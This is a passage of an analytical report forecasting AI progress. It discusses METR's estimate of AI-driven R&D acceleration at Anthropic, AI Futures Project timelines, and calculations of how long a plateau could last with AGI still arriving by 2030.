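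Feedback could also reduce the slowdown that a chip shortage would cause. If growth in compute fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, and the other inputs slowed in proportion, progress would be 3.4 times slower if the loop stayed at its present strength. G would have to rise from 0.41 now to about 0.83 to make up the whole loss. The loop could therefore prevent a plateau even if it were still too weak to sustain itself.

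### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly during its 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Its staff conducted about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. In its 5 November report, which thezvi quotes at length, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

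This judgement relies heavily on the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 that METR measured on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That figure depends heavily on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

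The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely without a large increase in other inputs, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

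METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. 80,000 Hours says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR agrees that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Todd also argued, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos Preview. In an internal survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, only one thought the model could already replace a junior research scientist.

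The case that AI contributed to the acceleration rests mostly on ruling out other causes, and it is weaker than the case that the acceleration happened. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR also gives reasons it might be wrong in either direction, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated improvements in real use.

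The possibility of a slow start deserves particular weight because OpenAI's internal index shows nothing close to a doubling. It rises 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than Epoch's 14 for the whole field. The companies' indices differ, so this doesn't refute METR's estimate. But it suggests some of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up, or may come from something its competitors don't yet have.

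### The missing evidence

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, METR's team did not entirely agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

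Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The writer thezvi wanted fewer redactions and supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

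Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate the figure. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But it has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. METR found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold.

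METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to support the conclusion drawn from it. This willingness to criticise the company is some reason to trust METR's judgement in November, though it can't replace the missing evidence.

### Waiting for experiments

Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than METR's estimate for the company suggests. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

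Even if an estimated twelvefold gain in productivity is accurate, research might only progress about twice as fast. Suppose people spend ten weeks of a 20-week project working and the other ten waiting for experiments. If AI makes them 12 times as fast, their work takes less than a week, but the project still takes nearly 11 weeks. The project is then about 1.85 times as fast, and further productivity gains can't raise that above two unless the experiments also become faster or fewer.

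Whether research works like this depends on how well AI labour can replace computing power. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from AI companies' past choices whether labour can replace compute. In one version of their model, labour replaces compute easily. In another, where experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour and compute are each of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

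Companies' behaviour suggests that AI labour is worth a good deal of compute. In the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold, though OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments. Anthropic also sped up without faster growth in training compute. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

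Better algorithms may themselves need more compute to be useful. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Automated researchers could then make many discoveries during a chip shortage without producing better models. Once the chips arrived, capability would jump, which is one way a plateau could end in acceleration. Research by Gundlach and colleagues supports a milder version of this, since they found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones.

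### Low-hanging fruit

AI might also speed up only the parts of research that suit it. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55% of the original cost. Further improvements to that process can save at most another 5%of the original. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then slows again unless AI becomes able to improve the other process too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but may reach only the low branches.

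METR tested its expenditure horizon on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4% per step. METR started the AI agents from step 78, after experts had already found many of the easier improvements. The best agent gained about 1.5%, much less than people had gained in an average step.

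This is good evidence against the idea that AI could already do the research alone, but weaker evidence against a useful feedback loop. People spent most of their time on the contest on ideas that failed, and AI agents might at least save them time by trying such ideas. AI companies also change their training methods often, and each change probably makes new easy improvements possible. Anthropic's staff told METR that progress still comes mainly from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

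A strong loop could also fail to speed up progress on many of the abilities AGI needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore get much better at programming, mathematics and tuning its own training while its judgement in a law firm or a hospital improved at the old rate. Progress might spread from narrow capabilities to broad ones, for example if AI researchers found a method that learns from far less data. But METR's twofold speed-up covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far it extends to other work.

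### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has a model that uses the loop to forecast dates. It divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming, and the stage ends when a company has an automated coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), at which point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In the third, SAR works on its own development. This stage includes the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, which the project calls top-expert-dominating AI. That is a higher bar than AGI.

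The model's feedback grows from stage to stage. An automated coder can run more experiments, but only as many as compute allows. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up progress even when compute is scarce. There is some evidence that taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 won half the time.

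At first the model relied mainly on METR's time horizon, extrapolated to the length an automated coder would need. As the forecasters lost confidence in their estimate of that length, they also drew on how much AI increases coders' productivity and on AI companies' revenue. But reported productivity gains can be much too high, and revenue depends on prices and customers as well as capability.

The model's forecasts have moved earlier several times. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029, and by spring it was mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance that SAR, a later milestone, would arrive before 2029. METR's report then prompted the largest change. Lifland and colleagues all moved their SAR forecasts to 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

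Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November was less than 4%. The acceleration also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, so they tried several methods for dating SAR.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
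| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their estimates too cautious. The last method includes it, but keeps only the small fraction of the model's runs in which feedback had already become unusually strong. When so few runs match an observation, the model may be wrong, and the runs that do match may be a poor guide to what comes next. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

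The agreement among the other methods is also weaker than it looks, because several of them rely on Anthropic's data or on the self-reports that METR distrusts, so one error could shift them all. The case for moving SAR to 2027 also depends heavily on where the true figure falls within METR's range. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. That is within the range Greenblatt had expected before the report, and it would remove much of the reason for the move.

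## What arrival by 2030 would require

If AI surpasses human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now forecast, AGI would probably follow by the end of 2030. For readers who doubt that forecast, the calculations below show how slow progress could be, or how long a plateau could last, with AGI still arriving by then. They cover the 48 months from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 and are illustrations rather than forecasts. Their results depend heavily on the starting horizon and on what counts as AGI.

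If the time horizon has to double n times, and progress stops completely for p months, each doubling can take

d = (48 − p)/n months

Only the length of the plateau matters here, not when it comes.

Suppose AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in spring 2026, takes 7.0 doublings. Without a plateau, each doubling could take 6.9 months, almost exactly METR's original trend of 207 days. A one-year plateau would cut the time per doubling to 5.2 months, a two-year plateau to 3.4 months, and a three-year plateau to 1.7 months.

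By November the best models had reportedly reached about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. The table also includes 80% horizons, which are several times shorter, and the much shorter horizons that OpenAI's success rates imply for its researchers' everyday work. The last four columns give the longest doubling time, in months, that would still bring the horizon to 2,000 hours by the end of 2030.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | No plateau | One flat year | Two flat years | Three flat years |
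|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks, November | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 16 hours at 50%, METR's tasks, spring | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 hours at 80%, METR's tasks, November (estimated) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, METR's tasks, spring | 9.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.2 hours at 50%, OpenAI's research | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
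| 12 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's research | 13.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The time horizon on METR's tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since 2023, and every 3.6 months according to the November reports. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, progress could stop for two years, resume at today's pace and still reach a working year by 2030. If progress stopped for three years, the horizon would then have to double every 2.1 months. The nearest precedent is the arrival of reasoning models, when the horizon doubled about every 2.6 months for nine months.

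On OpenAI's own research tasks, there is almost no room for a plateau. The 50% horizon needs to double every 4.9 months to reach a working year by 2030. It has doubled about every five months, a pace that would get it there in early 2031. The 80% horizon has barely grown and would need to double every 3.6 months. METR's horizons are better measured, but OpenAI's tasks are closer to what most people mean by work. 80,000 Hours also extrapolates to a general "digital worker", able to do most computer-based jobs, and expects it in the early 2030s.

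### Is a working year the right target?

Nobody has shown that a working year, though a convenient target, corresponds to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people had taken METR's original study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study offers little information about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

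One argument for requiring a longer horizon is Marcus's objection that METR's tasks take a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years. But METR counts work as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. By this definition, an accountant who works for a year may never do a year-long task, and a horizon of a week or a month might cover most of the job. A system that can run a year-long research project may therefore have a longer horizon than AGI requires.

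For each target, the next table gives the longest complete stop in horizon growth that would still allow arrival by the end of 2030, if the horizon doubles every 129 days the rest of the time.

| Starting horizon | One working month | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50%, METR's tasks | 39 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| 8 hours at 80%, METR's tasks | 29 months | 14 months | 8 months |
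| 12 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's research | 7 months | None, and 8 months late | None, and 15 months late |

Two people could agree about every measurement of the pace of progress and still disagree about whether to expect AGI by 2030. Someone who starts from 40 hours and considers a month enough can expect it despite a plateau of more than three years, but someone who starts from OpenAI's 12 minutes and requires a year can't, even if progress never slows from its present pace.

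Errors in METR's measurements matter less than this choice. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, if METR's estimates of human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ. That would lengthen or shorten the permissible plateau by about five months.

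Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, equivalent to roughly two months of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

### If the curve bends

Progress could also slow gradually rather than stop and restart. Starting from a 40-hour horizon at 50% success and today's doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would still reach a working year by the end of 2030 even if each doubling took nearly 30% longer than the one before. At 80% success, each doubling could take at most about 10% longer than the last.

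The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow to roughly threefold a year, which would give a similar result. If the slowdown began at the start of 2027, the horizon would double about every 7.6 months. It would grow from 40 hours to a working year by mid-2030, but the 80% horizon would not reach that length until the end of 2031.

On an S-curve in hours, the height of the ceiling matters more than the pace. If the horizon is now 40 hours and would double every 129 days without a ceiling, it would reach the one-year target of 2,000 hours in 24 months. A ceiling of 4,000 hours would delay this by only four months, and even a ceiling of 2,040 hours would allow arrival by the end of 2030. Only a ceiling between 2,000 and about 2,040 hours would therefore delay a one-year horizon past 2030 without preventing it. A forecaster who expects an S-curve to bring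 AGI in the late 2030s has to assume a slower early pace, a shorter starting horizon, or a later method with its own curve.

The curve could also bend upwards. Lifland and colleagues report that people strongly disagree about whether each doubling will need less effective compute than the last, and that their predictions can differ vastly as a result. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, beginning with 4.2 months. The total time for any number of doublings, however large, is then less than

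4.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.2/0.1 = 42 months

If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in mid-2030. This would remove the need to choose a finite horizon for AGI, and the starting point would matter much less. Even from 12 minutes, the horizon would reach a working year in about 32 months instead of 56. But the 10% reduction is an assumption, and it would be hard to detect in METR's data. Over three doublings, which take about a year, the doubling time would shorten from 4.2 months to 3.1, a smaller difference than METR found by starting its trend in 2024 instead of 2023.

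### A calculation without horizons

The AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast when the automated coder will arrive from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this forecast assumes that the added speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the added speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would be equivalent to making them 20 times as fast. The added speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times an unassisted engineer's speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in May 2028, leaving 31 months before the end of 2030 for a plateau or for everything AGI requires besides programming.

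This result depends less on the starting point than one might expect. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR experiment, as roughly a lower bound. Starting there, the added speed has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings. An automated coder would then arrive around May 2030, still in time but with only eight months to spare.

The doubling time is harder to defend. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the added speed doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo uses a longer doubling time because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend and because he partly defers to colleagues who think growth is slower. Employees probably overestimate uplift, but he points out that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias were increasing. It may well be, since staff now use far more agents and have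 less idea how long the work would have taken without them.

The forecasts for an automated coder that the same three people published that month also show how uncertain this kind of calculation is. Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland, whose median was the latest, gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

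### If computing power stands still

A plateau in the late 2020s would most likely come from a shortage of chips or money, and algorithms would have to improve faster to make up for it. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold (15⁴) over four years. For comparison, 80,000 Hours puts the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at a factor of 300,000.

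If training compute stands still for two of the four years, it grows only 25-fold in total. To reach 50,000 anyway, algorithms have to supply a factor of about 2,000, which means improving 6.7-fold a year throughout. In general, with compute growing c-fold a year and algorithms g-fold, a stop of p years raises the required rate of algorithmic progress to

g × c^(p/4)

The usual estimate of g is about three. 80,000 Hours bases this on a tenfold fall every two years in the compute needed for a given performance. The table also shows tenfold a year, the higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and twofold a year, a deliberately low case.

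| Present yearly gain in algorithms | Effective compute after four years | Gain needed if compute stops for one year | For two years | For three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10,000 times | 3.0 times | 4.5 times | 6.7 times |
| 3 times | 50,000 times | 4.5 times | 6.7 times | 10 times |
| 10 times | 6 million times | 15 times | 22 times | 33 times |

If algorithmic improvement rises from threefold to 6.7-fold a year, the pace of algorithmic research increases 1.7-fold on a logarithmic scale. A rise from tenfold to 22-fold is only a 1.35-fold increase, because compute contributes a smaller share of the total when algorithms improve faster. The required increase is larger if it comes late. If algorithms at first improve threefold a year while compute stands still, they have to improve 15-fold a year during the last two years to catch up.

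AGI may not require catching up with the trend. If the horizon keeps its present relation to effective compute, going from 40 hours to a working year requires about 220 times as much effective compute, rather than 50,000 times. Under the weaker relation that Whitfill and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes, it would require about 6,000 times as much. If compute stays flat for two years, algorithms would have to improve 1.7-fold to 3.9-fold a year, depending on the relation. Starting from a 12-minute horizon, even the stronger relation implies that about 330,000 times as much effective compute is needed, and algorithms would have to improve almost 11-fold a year.

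This calculation assumes that algorithms can keep improving while compute stays flat, which is its weakest part. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on experiments and falls towards zero if experiment compute stops growing. A halt in chip supply would then slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress, and the required gain would have to come from AI labour.

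OpenAI surveyed 101 of its researchers about a similar trade, iXBT reports, asking what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

If agents are worth 30% of a team's compute, losing them would be like cutting compute to 70% of its present level. At fivefold growth a year, regrowing the lost 30% would take a little under three months. By this rough measure, today's agents could replace about three months of growth in compute, not two years. The 30% figure comes from answers to a hypothetical question, which don't establish a real exchange rate, and agents are becoming more valuable. But agents also use compute. Their work at OpenAI has grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and if the supply of compute stopped growing, each further increase would leave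 less for experiments.

### Four years of progress in two

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs everything that four more years of steady progress would bring. After a plateau of p months, progress then has to run at

48/(48 − p)

times its trend pace. That is 1.3 times the trend after one flat year, twice after two and four times after three. This is much more demanding than a one-year horizon, since four years at 129 days per doubling would lengthen a 40-hour horizon to about 50 working years.

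METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best available comparison. It estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a speedup that would make up for a 23-month plateau. Speedups of 1.5 and 2.8, the ends of its interval, would make up for 16 and 31 months. OpenAI's index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's, which would make up for seven months.

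These figures depend on which pace counts as the trend. If a forecaster includes the past year's faster progress, Anthropic would have to double its pace again after two flat years, to nearly four times the rate of 2024 and 2025.

METR's finding also makes a plateau less likely. The speed-up is happening before any plateau, and METR saw no clear obstacle in the next 12 months. A plateau would need a cause strong enough to cancel both ordinary research and AI's contribution to it, and that cause would then have to disappear. The later acceleration would have to come from more copies of the same models, more chips or a new method. If METR's estimate is wrong, a plateau becomes more plausible, but there would no longer be as good a precedent for the acceleration after it.

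Training time also limits how late the acceleration can come. GPT-4's training took about three months. If the horizon had to double every 2.1 months after three flat years, it would grow 2.7-fold during a training run that long, so each new model would have to be a large improvement on the last. Developers can also improve models with shorter rounds of training, which would ease the limit. But in August Lifland and colleagues added training time to their forecasting model, because software improvements don't help until a company has trained them into a new system. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts.

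### Reliability, context and physical work

A 50% chance of finishing a year's work is a strange standard for matching skilled people. If METR's formula holds and 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% ones, reaching a 95% horizon of one working year would take 10.6 doublings from today's 50% horizon of 40 hours, or 45 months at the present pace. That would leave three months for a plateau. Reaching a 99% horizon of one working year would take 57 months, too long for arrival by 2030.

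The last of these standards is probably too strict, since people don't finish 99% of year-long projects either. High reliability matters more on short tasks, where employers take success for granted. On the same assumptions, AI would reach 99% reliability on one-hour tasks in about ten months and on eight-hour tasks in 23 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

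Knowledge of the job is harder to include in a calculation. A new hire improves by learning about colleagues, customers and past mistakes, but an AI system with a horizon of a working year might still start each project without that knowledge. In jobs that depend on context, a longer horizon may never make up for an inability to learn from experience, while a system that can learn may need only a much shorter horizon.

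Judgement is a related problem, because reinforcement learning works less well where results are hard to check. Training on long tasks would also be slow, even if a computer could check the results. An agent working around the clock at five times human speed would need 17 days for a single attempt at a task that takes a human 2,000 hours. Developers may not need to train on such long tasks if skills from shorter ones carry over.

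The calculation also leaves out physical work. A forecaster whose definition of AGI includes plumbing or nursing needs a separate estimate for robots, and a horizon on software tasks is almost no help in making it.

### The requirements beside the record

Unless a row says otherwise, the target is a horizon of 2,000 hours at 50% success, starting from 40 hours on METR's tasks.

| Shape of progress to the end of 2030 | Requirement | Nearest observed value |
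|---|---|---|
| Steady | A doubling every 8.5 months | 3.6 to 4.2 months recently, 6.8 months in METR's original trend |
| Steady, starting from 2.2 hours on OpenAI's research tasks | A doubling every 4.9 months | About 5 months, from March to October 2026 |
| Steady, starting from 12 minutes at 80% on OpenAI's research tasks | A doubling every 3.6 months | About two years, on very rough data |
| Gradual slowdown | Each doubling at most 30% longer than the last | No clear lengthening so far |
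| S-curve in hours | A ceiling of at least 2,040 hours | About 40 hours reached, with no ceiling visible |
| One flat year, then steady | A doubling every 6.4 months | 3.6 to 4.2 months recently |
| Two flat years, then steady | A doubling every 4.3 months | 3.6 to 4.2 months recently |
| Three flat years, then steady | A doubling every 2.1 months | 2.6 months, for nine months in 2024 and 2025 |
| Two years of flat compute, then back on trend by 2030 | Algorithms that improve 6.7-fold a year throughout | About threefold, or tenfold on one estimate |
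| Two flat years, then back on trend by 2030 | Twice the trend pace for two years | 1.9 times at Anthropic over one year, about 1.2 times at OpenAI |
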